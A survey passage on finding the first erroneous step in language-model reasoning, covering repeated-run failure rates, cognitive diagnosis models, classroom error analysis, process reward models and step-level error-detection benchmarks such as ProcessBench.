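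Four language models read the records and tried to name the first mistake in each attempt. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where that chance fell most. The models tended to choose a step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, but the chance of success often fell most while the agent was still reading files.

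In 30 of the 47 attempts, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half or more of the loss. The step with the largest fall was also hard to find. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure with an average of 276 restarts per attempt, it identified that exact step only 28% of the time.

A step can contain a mistake even if the chance of success doesn't fall there. If an agent nearly always makes the same mistake at that step, its chance of success is already low beforehand, so the mistake barely lowers it. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A substitution test could reveal such a mistake because it supplies a correct answer that the agent rarely finds by itself.

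## Was the failure a one-off slip or a systematic one?

A substitution test can explain one failed run, but it can't show whether the model would fail at the same step again. A model that prices the notebooks at 24 dollars may have miscounted them once, or it may miscount them in half of its runs. A slip is an error the model makes in some runs on a sub-question it usually answers correctly, so running the model several times and taking the most common answer will often remove it. A systematic failure recurs until someone changes the prompt, the training or the tools.

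Imani and colleagues write that the FFS distinguishes "isolated mistakes from systematic errors", but they give no procedure or results for this. One FFS can't distinguish them, because both kinds of error look the same in a single run. TRACE's regions of agreement don't distinguish them either, because they sort whole runs rather than sub-questions.

### Counting failures over repeated runs

A checker can separate the two by repeating the run and counting:

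1. The model answers the same sub-questions many times, starting from scratch each time and with the same settings.
2. In every run, including those with a right final answer, the checker marks each sub-answer right or wrong and records the first wrong one.
3. For each sub-question, the checker keeps only the runs in which all its inputs are right, meaning the earlier answers it depends on.
4. The failure rate of the sub-question is the share of those runs in which the model gets it wrong.

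As a formula,

failure rate of Qᵢ = (runs with right inputs and a wrong answer to Qᵢ) / (runs with right inputs to Qᵢ).

Suppose a model attempts the shopping problem 20 times and gets the final answer wrong in 12 runs, with one original error in each of those 12. In the first case below, the error is at the notebooks in ten runs, at the pens in one and at the discount in one. In the second case, it is at the pens, notebooks, total and discount in three runs each.

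| | Concentrated: wrong in all runs | Concentrated: failure rate | Spread: wrong in all runs | Spread: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Notebooks | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Total | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Discount | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
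| Final answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

When the checker counts only runs with right inputs, the notebooks stand out in the first case and nothing stands out in the second. The discount's 27% error rate is higher than the pens' 15%, but if the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 35% of the time. If the checker counted every wrong answer, the discount would look like a bigger problem than the notebooks in both cases, because most of the wrong discounts come from earlier wrong answers.

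The error rate for a step should be calculated over all runs, including successful ones. In the first case, ten of the 12 failed runs (83%) went wrong at the notebooks, but the model gets the notebooks wrong in only half of all runs.

The failure rate also counts errors that the FFS leaves out, such as a wrong price for the notebooks in a run that already got the pens wrong.

A majority answer is a poor reference for this purpose. Suppose the model priced the notebooks at 24 dollars in 14 of the 20 runs and made no other mistakes. The majority answers would then be 24, 60 and 6, so all 14 failed runs would match them at every sub-question and none would have an FFS. The checker would mark the six correct runs wrong on the notebook sub-question. Finding the most systematic failures therefore requires a reference from outside the model's own runs, and a vote among several models may not be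 reliable either, because models share many errors.

### How many runs are enough?

If a model fails a sub-question with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least k failures in n runs is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to x = n,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x runs fail. The table gives this chance for three true failure rates.

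| Result | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 run | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 failures in 2 runs | 1% | 9% | 25% |
| At least 4 failures in 8 runs | 0.5% | 19% | 64% |
| At least 6 failures in 20 runs | 1.1% | 58% | 98% |

Four or more failures in eight runs would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were 10%, so they are good evidence that the failure is more than an occasional slip. But a model that fails half the time would have fewer than four failures in 36% of such tests. Using twenty runs and a threshold of six failures reduces the chance of missing such a model to about 2%.

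There is no natural line between a slip and a systematic failure, however many times the model is run. A sub-question that the model fails 40% of the time fits the definition of a slip, because the model usually gets it right, but few people would want to ignore it. Reporting the failure rate and its uncertainty is more informative. For example, ten failures in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73% for the true rate.

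Testing many sub-questions at once produces false alarms. TRACE's benchmark has about 3,700 pairs of sub-questions and answers. If a model's true failure rate were 10% on every sub-question, it would still fail about 19 of them four or more times in eight runs. A checker can screen out false alarms by testing the flagged sub-questions again in new runs. For the same reason, the run in which a failure was first noticed shouldn't count as evidence that the failure is systematic.

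Late sub-questions are harder to test because fewer runs reach them with correct inputs. In the concentrated case above, only nine of the 20 runs can be used to test the discount step. The checker can run the model more often or supply the correct inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Flash. Supplying the inputs makes every run usable, but the result then describes how the model performs when the earlier steps have been done for it.

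### Temperature and fragile errors

A failure rate holds only for the settings under which it was measured, the most obvious of which is temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely words. A word with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Suppose the model must choose between two possible words, and that choice decides whether it uses the wrong number of notebooks.

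| Chance of the wrong word at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 51% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 94% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs are nearly identical, and twenty provide little more information than one. Rare slips disappear, while an error with a 51% probability recurs every time. It looks as systematic as an error with an 80% probability, even though a small change in wording might be enough to prevent it.

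Real answers depend on many words, so the effect of temperature is harder to predict. Before filtering, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 51.4% at temperature 0 to 44.1% at 0.4 when TRACE used sub-questions from exploration. With sub-questions from exploitation, it rose from 41.3% to 47.5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance. TRACE varies the temperature between runs, so a failure rate pooled across them would not describe the model at any one temperature.

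Changing the problem slightly is a better way to test whether an error is fragile than repeating the same problem. The checker could rename the notebooks, reorder the sentences or ask for seven notebooks instead of five. If the error still occurs, it is less likely to depend on a particular phrase.

### Does the same skill fail in other problems?

Repeated runs of one problem show that the model fails a certain sub-question, but not whether it has trouble with a wider skill. A model may misread one price list and read every other one correctly. To find out, a checker needs many problems in which each sub-question is labeled with the skill it requires.

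Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024) built such a collection, *We-Math*, from about 6,500 school mathematics problems with images. Three experts labelled each problem with one or more of 67 concepts, such as the perimeter of a square, and kept only the labels that at least two of them agreed on. Experts also split problems that need two or three concepts into one-step problems, each testing one concept. The answer to each step appears in the image or text of the next, so a model never has to build on its own mistake. The last step is the original question with the earlier results supplied.

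They then compared each model's answers to the one-step problems with its answer to the full problem:

| | Full problem wrong | Full problem right |
|---|---|---|
| All one-step problems right | Inadequate generalization | Complete mastery |
| At least one one-step problem wrong | Insufficient knowledge | Rote memorization |

The smaller test set contains 525 multi-step problems and the 1,215 one-step problems that make them up. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The shares below come from the paper's counts.

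| Model | Insufficient knowledge | Inadequate generalization | Complete mastery | Rote memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 15.2% | 35.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.9% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 50.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 23.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 78.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 17.1% |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's main difficulty had moved from knowledge to generalization, although it still had twice as many cases of insufficient knowledge as of poor generalization.

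A slip can put a problem in any of the four categories, although their names suggest lasting traits. A model that knows every concept may still get a one-step problem wrong once and the full problem right, which the strict rule counts as rote memorization. Because models are unstable, Qiao and colleagues also offer a loose rule, which counts a full problem the model got right as rote memorization only if it got all the one-step problems wrong. Of the full problems that GPT-4o got right, the strict rule classes 34.2% as rote memorization and the loose rule only 1.1%.

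The strict figure is not good evidence of memorizing. GPT-4o got 72.8% of the one-step problems right. If its errors were independent, it would have missed at least one step in 47% of the two-step problems and 61% of the three-step ones, whether or not it got the full problem right. The actual rate was 34.2%, lower than both. Repeating each question several times would show which wrong steps were slips.

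A separate experiment gives better evidence that some of the failures involved missing knowledge. Qiao and colleagues wrote a short description of each concept and gave models the relevant descriptions with each problem. This clearly reduced cases of insufficient knowledge but barely changed inadequate generalization.

Their analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes also shows how labels can reveal a pattern. GPT-4o made knowledge errors in more than 45 of the 67 concepts. It made no visual errors in more than 38 concepts, but it made more than ten of them in "Understanding Angles" alone. This concentration suggests that GPT-4o has systematic difficulty reading angles from images.

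*We-Math 2.0* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extended the labels to 491 concepts. Its test set, MathBookEval, has 1,000 problems that each use between one and ten concepts, and experts matched each solution step to a concept. Finer labels can identify a weakness more precisely, but they leave fewer problems for each concept. The original test set has about 18 one-step problems per concept, while MathBookEval has only about two problems for every concept it covers, although many of those problems test several concepts.

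The newer project's training data also contain sets of problems with the same question and concept but different figures. A triangle may be acute in one version and obtuse in another, which changes the answer. Similar variants could show whether an error is limited to one figure or recurs across figures that involve the same concept.

### Slip and guess parameters

Educational testing has a formal way to distinguish missing skills from accidental errors. Cognitive diagnosis models use a test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills they have. One of the most common is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate".

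DINA starts with a table called a Q-matrix, which records which skills each question requires. Let qⱼₖ be 1 if question j requires skill k and 0 otherwise, and let αᵢₖ be 1 if test taker i has that skill and 0 otherwise. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) gives the "ideal response" as a product over all the skills:

ηᵢⱼ = ∏ₖ αᵢₖ^qⱼₖ.

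The result is 1 if the test taker has every required skill and 0 if any is missing. Skills that the question doesn't require have no effect, because any α raised to the power of 0 counts as 1.

Two parameters then allow for accidents. As *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) defines them, the slip parameter s is the probability of an error by someone with all the required skills, and the guess parameter g is the probability of a right answer by someone who lacks at least one. The chance of a right answer is therefore

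P(right) = (1 − sⱼ)^ηᵢⱼ × gⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ).

Suppose the whole shopping problem requires multiplication, addition and percentages, and that s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. A model with all three skills gets it right 90% of the time. A model gets it right only 20% of the time whether it lacks just percentages or all three skills. This all-or-nothing rule is often too strict, so *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* uses a generalized version, G-DINA, in which having some of the skills can raise the chance of a correct answer.

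DINA is still used for physics tests, such as the one in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026). *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to language models, treating their answers to benchmark questions as evidence of which skills they have.

The model can combine evidence from different problems. Suppose a language model gets four of eight questions on the same skill wrong, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.25. The chance of exactly four wrong answers is 0.46% if the language model has the skill and 8.7% if it lacks it, so this result is about 19 times as likely without the skill.

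But neither explanation fits well. We would expect about one error in eight if the model had the skill, and about six in eight if it didn't. A language model that succeeds half the time may have the skill only for some wordings or numbers, and basic DINA has no state for partial mastery. Repeating one question doesn't solve this problem, because eight failures on the notebooks question are strong evidence about that question but aren't equivalent to failures on eight different questions.

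### Newman's interviews

Teachers looked for the point at which a pupil stopped making progress long before researchers looked for the first wrong step in a model's reasoning. In Melbourne in 1976, Newman, a lecturer in reading education, gave a 40-question mathematics test to 917 sixth-grade pupils. She and her assistants interviewed 124 of the lowest scorers about their 3,002 errors. *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980) describes the method and results.

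The interviewer asked the pupil to try the question again without help, then made five requests in a fixed order. The first stage at which the pupil failed determined the type of error.

| Stage | Request to the pupil | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the question aloud | 13% |
| Comprehension | Explain what it is asking | 22% |
| Transformation | Explain how to find the answer | 12% |
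| Process skills | Work it out, explaining each step | 26% |
| Encoding | Write down the answer | 2% |
| Carelessness or motivation | No particular stage | 25% |

The second attempt helped interviewers recognise careless errors. Pupils repeated more than 70% of their errors, which suggests that most were not accidents. But a single retry is only a rough test. A pupil who fails a type of question half the time will pass half of the retries, and the interviewer may then mistake a real difficulty for carelessness.

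Newman's rule doesn't show whether a pupil could have completed the later stages. Someone who misreads the question may still be able to do the arithmetic. Casey, a mathematics teacher, adapted the interview for problems with several steps by having interviewers correct each error and let the pupil continue, which resembles supplying a language model with the correct inputs. In 38% of the wrong answers, the pupil had made three or more errors, so recording only the first failure can miss much of what went wrong.

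Clements's figures show why a checker should use failure rates instead of shares of errors. Fifth-grade pupils made 2.6 errors each through carelessness or poor motivation, and seventh-grade pupils made 2.5. Yet these errors were 22% of the fifth graders' total and 35% of the seventh graders', because the older pupils made fewer errors of other kinds.

The same difficulty affects *ThinkWise* (2026), a study of a training method for models that reason about images. The researchers classified 200 errors from each model, taken from We-Math and three other test sets. After training, two types of error fell by 6.1 and 8.4 points, while reasoning and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5. Because the sample was fixed at 200 errors per model, a fall in some types meant a rise in others. The researchers rightly warn that the increases don't mean the model got worse at reasoning or arithmetic.

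### "Bugs" in subtraction

Newman's stages show where a pupil fails but not what the pupil does wrong there. When 2,826 Australian pupils worked out 940 − 586, which is 354, they gave 200 different answers. The most common wrong answer, which Clements gives as 446, is the result of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever digit is on top (9 − 5, 8 − 4 and 6 − 0).

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) developed a computer system to find the faulty procedures behind such errors. They called these procedures bugs. In *Repair Theory*, a later account of the work, Brown and VanLehn (1980) count errors as systematic if some procedure would produce the pupil's wrong answers. A proposed bug must predict which questions the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer. Because a bug has to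 explain a whole test, random errors are unlikely to match one by accident. Brown and VanLehn use "slip" only for a mistake the pupil did not intend.

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) reports a systematic error in the work of a pupil whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, the boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. He correctly turned a word problem into 2,975 + 1,828, but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. In the units column, 5 + 8 = 13, and he wrote 1. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems. The same bug appeared in his multiplication, so one faulty skill explained his failures in addition, word problems and multiplication.

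A systematic difficulty can produce different wrong answers at different times. Brown and VanLehn propose that a pupil who lacks part of a procedure gets stuck on some problems and improvises. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn reports that pupils may replace one bug with another within a short time, which he calls bug migration. Their answers then change, although the missing knowledge may be the same.

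VanLehn also describes a bug that he attributes to a missing part of the procedure. When borrowing from a zero, the pupil changes the zero to nine but doesn't take one from the next column. For 502 − 47, this gives 555 instead of 455. The pupil either never learned the rest of the step or has forgotten it.

Bugs explain only some pupils' errors. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

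### From pupils to models

Brown and Burton's demand for exact predictions works just as well for a language model. Suppose a model repeatedly answers that five notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 24 dollars in total. If the bug is that it always counts one notebook too many, it should answer 32 dollars for seven notebooks and 44 for ten. If it instead gives the correct answers, 28 and 40, the original error probably came from something in that problem.

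Bug migration is another reason to record the wrong values as well as the failure rate. If a model gets the notebooks wrong in ten of 20 runs, its failure rate is 50% whether the wrong answers match or differ. If all ten are 24, the model may be following one faulty rule. If all ten are different, it may have no rule and be improvising, or its errors may be unrelated.

Like Newman's rule, *ThinkWise* classifies a model's error by the first stage to fail. It counts an error as one of reasoning only if the model has read the image correctly, and as one of calculation only if both the reading and the reasoning are right.

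The interviews transfer less well to models. A pupil's explanation can be wrong, but a model's written explanation may also have little connection with how the model reached its answer, as the experiments with planted mistakes suggested. Carelessness and motivation have no clear equivalent in models. A model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember its last attempt if each run starts afresh. A checker can therefore repeat a question hundreds of times, whereas Newman's interviews took two hours per pupil and allowed only one retry.

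Skill labels are the most uncertain of the borrowed ideas, because even pupils don't always apply a skill equally well in different settings. In one Melbourne school, 45% of 126 pupils could work out 1 − ¼, but 78% could say how much of a cake was left after someone took one of four equal parts. Clements swapped the order of the questions at a second school and found a similar gap. Both questions require the same subtraction, so a Q-matrix might give them the same label. Labels based on school subjects may fit language models even less well. In *We-Math 2.0*, Qiao and colleagues cite evidence that what models find difficult does not closely follow the levels at which people learn. When a model's failures fall under one label, it should therefore be tested on new problems that use that skill, in several wordings, before anyone concludes that it lacks the skill.

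## How do methods that read a written solution find its first error?

Step-level error detection starts from an existing solution, so nobody has to write sub-questions. A judge, either a person or a model, reads the problem and the solution's numbered steps. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or reports that no step is wrong.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 1 of the solution correctly states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 2 correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 3 states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is wrong because the two values have opposite signs. The solution therefore replaces cos 208° with cos 28° and gets a wrong final answer, when the correct value of n is 152. The judge should return step 3.

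Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a calculation error, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it leaves out a condition or justification the solution needs.

Labelling often stops at the first error because graders disagree about how to mark the steps that build on it. Stopping there also saves work, since a model can learn to judge steps without labels past the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that researchers who build training data then mark every step before the error right and every step after it wrong. This mislabels some later steps. If a solution to the shopping problem mispriced the pens and then priced the notebooks correctly, the notebook price would still be marked wrong.

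ProcessBench scores a judge separately on faulty and clean solutions. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names the exact first wrong step, and b is the share of clean solutions that it passes, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that passes every solution scores 0 because it never finds an error. A judge that finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of error-free ones scores 0.72, usually written as 72.

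### Labels written by people

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, with individual steps labelled by people. Researchers use such labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a new solution. They then take the first step that scores below a chosen threshold as the first error.

Good labels take a lot of skilled work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours to label 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify*, a test built from recent mathematics olympiads, or about two and a half hours each. Sun and colleagues report that an annotator needed only about ten minutes for each solution in LSR-Ben, which covers science and logic, but at least three people had to label each one.

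### Completing the solution many times

Researchers can label steps without people if they know the correct final answer. They cut a solution off after step t and have a model complete it several times from there. The value of the solution so far is

cₜ = (completions with the right final answer) / (all completions from step t).

Math-Shepherd, an early version of this method, runs completions after every step and counts a step as right if at least one completion from it reaches the correct answer.

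*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that searches with much less computation. It cuts a wrong solution in the middle and runs eight completions from that point. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half is presumed right and the search moves to the second half. If all eight fail, the search moves to the first half. This closely resembles divide-and-query in algorithmic debugging, with completions taking the place of the programmer's answers.

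OmegaPRM divides a solution into about 16 pieces. Suppose the first error is in piece 11. The search might go as follows, with invented results:

| Cut after piece | Completions that succeed | Pieces that may contain the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 0 of 8 | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 3 of 8 | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | 0 of 8 | 11 |

The search takes four checks and 32 completions. Checking after each of the first 15 pieces would take 15 checks and 120 completions. In general, the number of checks the search needs grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces.

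Luo and colleagues also keep the completions and search the wrong ones for further errors. With the same amount of computing, they produced 15 million step labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. A year later, *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applied halving to about 553,000 wrong solutions.

### When halving fails

The search assumes that some completions started before the first error will succeed and that none started after it will. Either assumption can be false.

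A model may recover from an error. In the shopping run with the notebooks at 24 dollars, the model recounted the notebooks and reached the right answer in one rerun out of five. At that rate, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If one does, the search would discard the half that contains the error and report a later step, which may be correct, as the first error.

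A model may also fail from a correct start because the rest of the problem is hard. If only 10% of completions from a correct point succeed, eight completions will all fail 43% of the time. The search will then place the first error too early.

Running more completions reduces the second problem but makes the first one worse:

| Completions per check | Chance of passing an error that the model recovers from 5% of the time | Chance of rejecting a correct start that leads to success 10% of the time |
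|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 32 | 81% | 3% |

Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for their model, which should reduce both kinds of mistake. They acknowledge that the remaining labels are noisy and leave a full comparison with human labels to future work.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recovery is common enough to matter, although it did not study halving. The researchers planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four open models. On school mathematics problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning still ended at a wrong result.

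In ordinary runs without planted errors, models reached a wrong result in their reasoning and then the right final answer less than 2% of the time, but their reasoning was rarely wrong in those runs. When their reasoning on the school problems did go wrong, they still ended with the right answer about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. Models may catch planted errors more easily than their own. But even if every faulty solution had a recovery rate of only 5% to 11%, at least one of eight completions would reach the right answer between a third and three-fifths of the time, and the method would then miss the error.

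Completions also cannot find silent errors, because the search begins with a wrong final answer. The 2025 project that searched 553,000 wrong solutions added about 180,000 solutions with right final answers and marked every step in them as right. That is fairly safe for easy problems. In ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to school problems. In the hardest set, from olympiads, they found errors in 51.8%, so marking every step as right would mislabel about half of those solutions.

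Pandit and colleagues point out that completions show whether a step can still lead to the right final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so the method does not apply to it directly.

Cost also limits these methods, even with a faster search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that producing one training example through a search with completions can use up to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which can cost hundreds of dollars. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) attributes part of the inefficiency to procedures that do not adapt to the step or solution they are labelling.

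Models trained on labels made this way have also been worse at finding first errors. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels, and it located first errors better than the existing open models they tested, several of which were trained on labels derived from completions. The models differed in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatically generated "pseudo labels" scored very low on ProcessBench and that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

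### Judges that reason before they decide

A basic process reward model returns a score without an explanation. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an analysis of each step before judging it.

One method first trains a model to divide its own solutions into coherent pieces, because splitting at line breaks often separates a sentence from its equation. It then runs 16 completions from each piece and uses the results to label the pieces. One version of the labels compares the success rate before and after a piece. A piece that lowers the rate from 60% to 10% counts as wrong even though some completions still succeed, which partly addresses the problem of completions that recover from an error. Finally, the method trains a judge model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the label.

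The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on ProcessBench:

| Judge | Smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict only, ordinary training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Gives a verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reasons first, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning and written reasoning each added about 12 points for the larger model. Written reasoning added only 2 points for the smaller one, perhaps because its analysis was often poor.

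The choice of labels also affected the score. The larger judge scored 53.8 when one successful completion was enough to count a piece as right, and 61.9 when the labels also took account of the change in success rate. An ordinary classifier trained on this second set of labels scored 39.7. Producing the labels took about 14 days on eight graphics processors.

Xiong and colleagues describe the score as an average over solutions with right and wrong final answers, but ProcessBench groups solutions by whether they contain an error. If they calculated the score that way, their figures are not exactly comparable with others on this benchmark. Comparisons within the table are unaffected.

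### Checking a step only against its premises

A judge that reads a whole solution has to pick out the few earlier lines that matter for each step. Premise-based checking removes the other lines and keeps only the step's premises, which are the earlier steps it directly relies on. For the shopping total, the premises are the two costs. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a judge can verify it.

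These methods have a model list the premises of each step, which turns the solution into a dependency graph. Asking for all of a step's premises at once worked better than asking about each earlier step in turn, which often added indirect premises. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school problems and 90% in harder competition problems. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one because it can make a correct step impossible to verify.

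The judge then checks each step against its premises, and the graph distinguishes original errors from those inherited from earlier steps. The table shows how often two models correctly labelled steps in solutions that reached wrong final answers to school problems.

| Model | Earlier steps shown | Correct steps | Original errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
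| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The gain is largest on inherited errors, but much of it comes from the graph. A program marks a valid step as an inherited error whenever one of its premises is wrong, so the model doesn't have to detect the inheritance. The smaller gain on original errors is better evidence that hiding irrelevant steps helps, though some of that gain may come from replacing one general question with separate checks for calculation and logic.

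This also causes more false alarms. On fully correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 90.6% to 51.0%. False alarms are especially harmful in a search for the first error, because a false alarm before the real error makes the result wrong. If a judge has an independent 6% chance of rejecting each correct step, it has a 27% chance of rejecting at least one of five correct steps.

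Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors are easier to detect than errors a model made itself. With premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in school solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with a model's own errors. Tests that rely on planted errors may therefore overstate a judge's accuracy. The study used models from 2024, and a newer model may need less help to ignore irrelevant steps.

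*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) adds outside checks to the graph. Its system, ReasonDiag, splits a chain of thought into sentences, discards those that make no checkable claim and links the others to their premises. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical claims, a language model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether the formulas are consistent. The interface marks a valid step in red if it depends on a wrong one.

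In one of their examples, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The reasoning gives the launch year as 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The web search can show that the launch year is wrong and should be 1990, while the subtraction is correct given the year used.

In another case, a student used the interface to examine 97 steps of reasoning about a calculation. She selected the final answer, which the system had marked as depending on an error, and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there.

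Chen and colleagues tested the automatic part on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. It found 80.1% of the wrong sentences, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, which also had the better combined score (0.470 against 0.386).

The researchers deliberately accepted false alarms, because a user can dismiss one more easily than find an error the system missed. The system flags a fact if web sources conflict or it finds no sources, and the solver rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. This makes sense for a tool that directs a person's attention, but a program that automatically took the first flagged sentence as the first error would often be wrong.

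### How well do models find the first error?

ProcessBench was the starting point in 2024, and the best open model at the time, QwQ-32B-Preview, performed about as well on it as GPT-4o. Later benchmarks use harder problems or other subjects. The table gives leading scores for finding the first error.

| Benchmark | Material | Who labelled it | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (2024) | 3,400 solutions in mathematics | Three to five experts, three of whom had to agree | Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0, GPT-5.5 80.1 |
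| Hard2Verify (2025) | 200 solutions to olympiad problems, 1,860 steps | Experts, with three rounds of review | GPT-5 69.7, gpt-oss-120B 60.6 |
| LSR-Ben (2026) | 3,595 solutions in science and logic | Three annotators, at least two of whom had to agree | Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4, GPT-5.5 58.9 |
| AudioProcessBench (2026) | 3,872 solutions about sound recordings, 23,497 steps | Two models, with human review | Gemini 3 Flash 63.5, Qwen3-Omni-30B 54.6 |

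The scores for ProcessBench and LSR-Ben come from Sun and colleagues' 2026 tests. The Hard2Verify scores are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. The first three benchmarks use the same scoring formula, but *AudioProcessBench* uses a different measure, on which random guessing would score 2.6.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 20 points lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, so success in mathematics does not carry over fully to other subjects. The scores of specialised judges fell even more. The strongest process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.4 on LSR-Ben and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Within LSR-Ben, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest on deductive problems (50.1), which also have the longest solutions, averaging 21 steps. It scored highest on inductive problems (75.6), whose solutions average about 11 steps.

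Models also differ in whether they tend to flag a step too early or miss the first error. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.5 named the right step in 40.2% of LSR-Ben's faulty solutions, named an earlier step in 41.7%, and missed the first error in 18.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B named an earlier step in only 16.6% but missed the first error in 56.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of judge because their weaknesses differ. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 50.1 to 58.9, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 63.8 to 64.4.

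Finding the first error is harder than noticing that a solution contains one. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for separating faulty solutions from correct ones, about 20 points more than for naming the first wrong step. More than three-quarters of the benchmark is open-ended problems, such as proofs, and a step earns no credit if it depends on an earlier mistake or uses a result without enough justification. Weaker judges tended to mark nearly every step as correct, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5.

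A model may judge its own solutions poorly. On *AudioProcessBench*, the two strongest open models, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, were worse at judging their own solutions than other models' solutions. The same misunderstanding probably affects both the solution and the check.

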